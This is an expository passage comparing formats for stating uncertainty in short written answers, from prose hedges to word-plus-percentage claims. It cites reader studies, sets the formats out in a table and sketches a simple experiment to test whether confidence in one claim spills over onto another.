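The prose is the easiest to read, but "probably" could mean 55% to one reader and 80% to another. The numbers are clearer, but if somebody copies the last sentence without its bracket, an unlikely claim becomes a flat statement that the leak decided the election. Readers may also not take numbers as a sign of doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people rated a current statistic as more uncertain when words described the uncertainty (4.54) than when the text mentioned none (3.72). A numerical range made no difference (3.70). Those ranges were for statistics, so a percentage attached to a claim may work differently.

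The table can hold both grades and the reasons that helped Duke's participants. But it is the longest format, and its four neat rows may make weak guesses look carefully measured.

| Format | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Hedges in prose | Tested: people read the same word differently. |
| Words with numbers | Tested: people understand the likelihood better. |
| A separate confidence level | Tested: many people confuse it with likelihood, but reasons can help. |
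| A support label on every sentence | Tested on 18 people, and only against a more helpful tool. |
| One row for each claim type | Only proposed. |

For a short answer, the best-supported format is probably one sentence per claim that gives the confidence level as both a word and a number, such as "The leak is unlikely to have decided the election (about 30%)", plus a reason wherever confidence is low. No published experiment seems to have tested even this format on several claims about the same event.

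Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give groups of readers the same four claims in different formats and ask how probable each one is. For half of each group, they would change only the stated likelihood that the leak happened, from 60% to 98%. They would then ask all readers how likely it is that the leak decided the election, assuming it happened. If the readers who saw 98% gave higher answers, they would be letting their confidence in one claim affect their confidence in another, even though the text kept the two separate.
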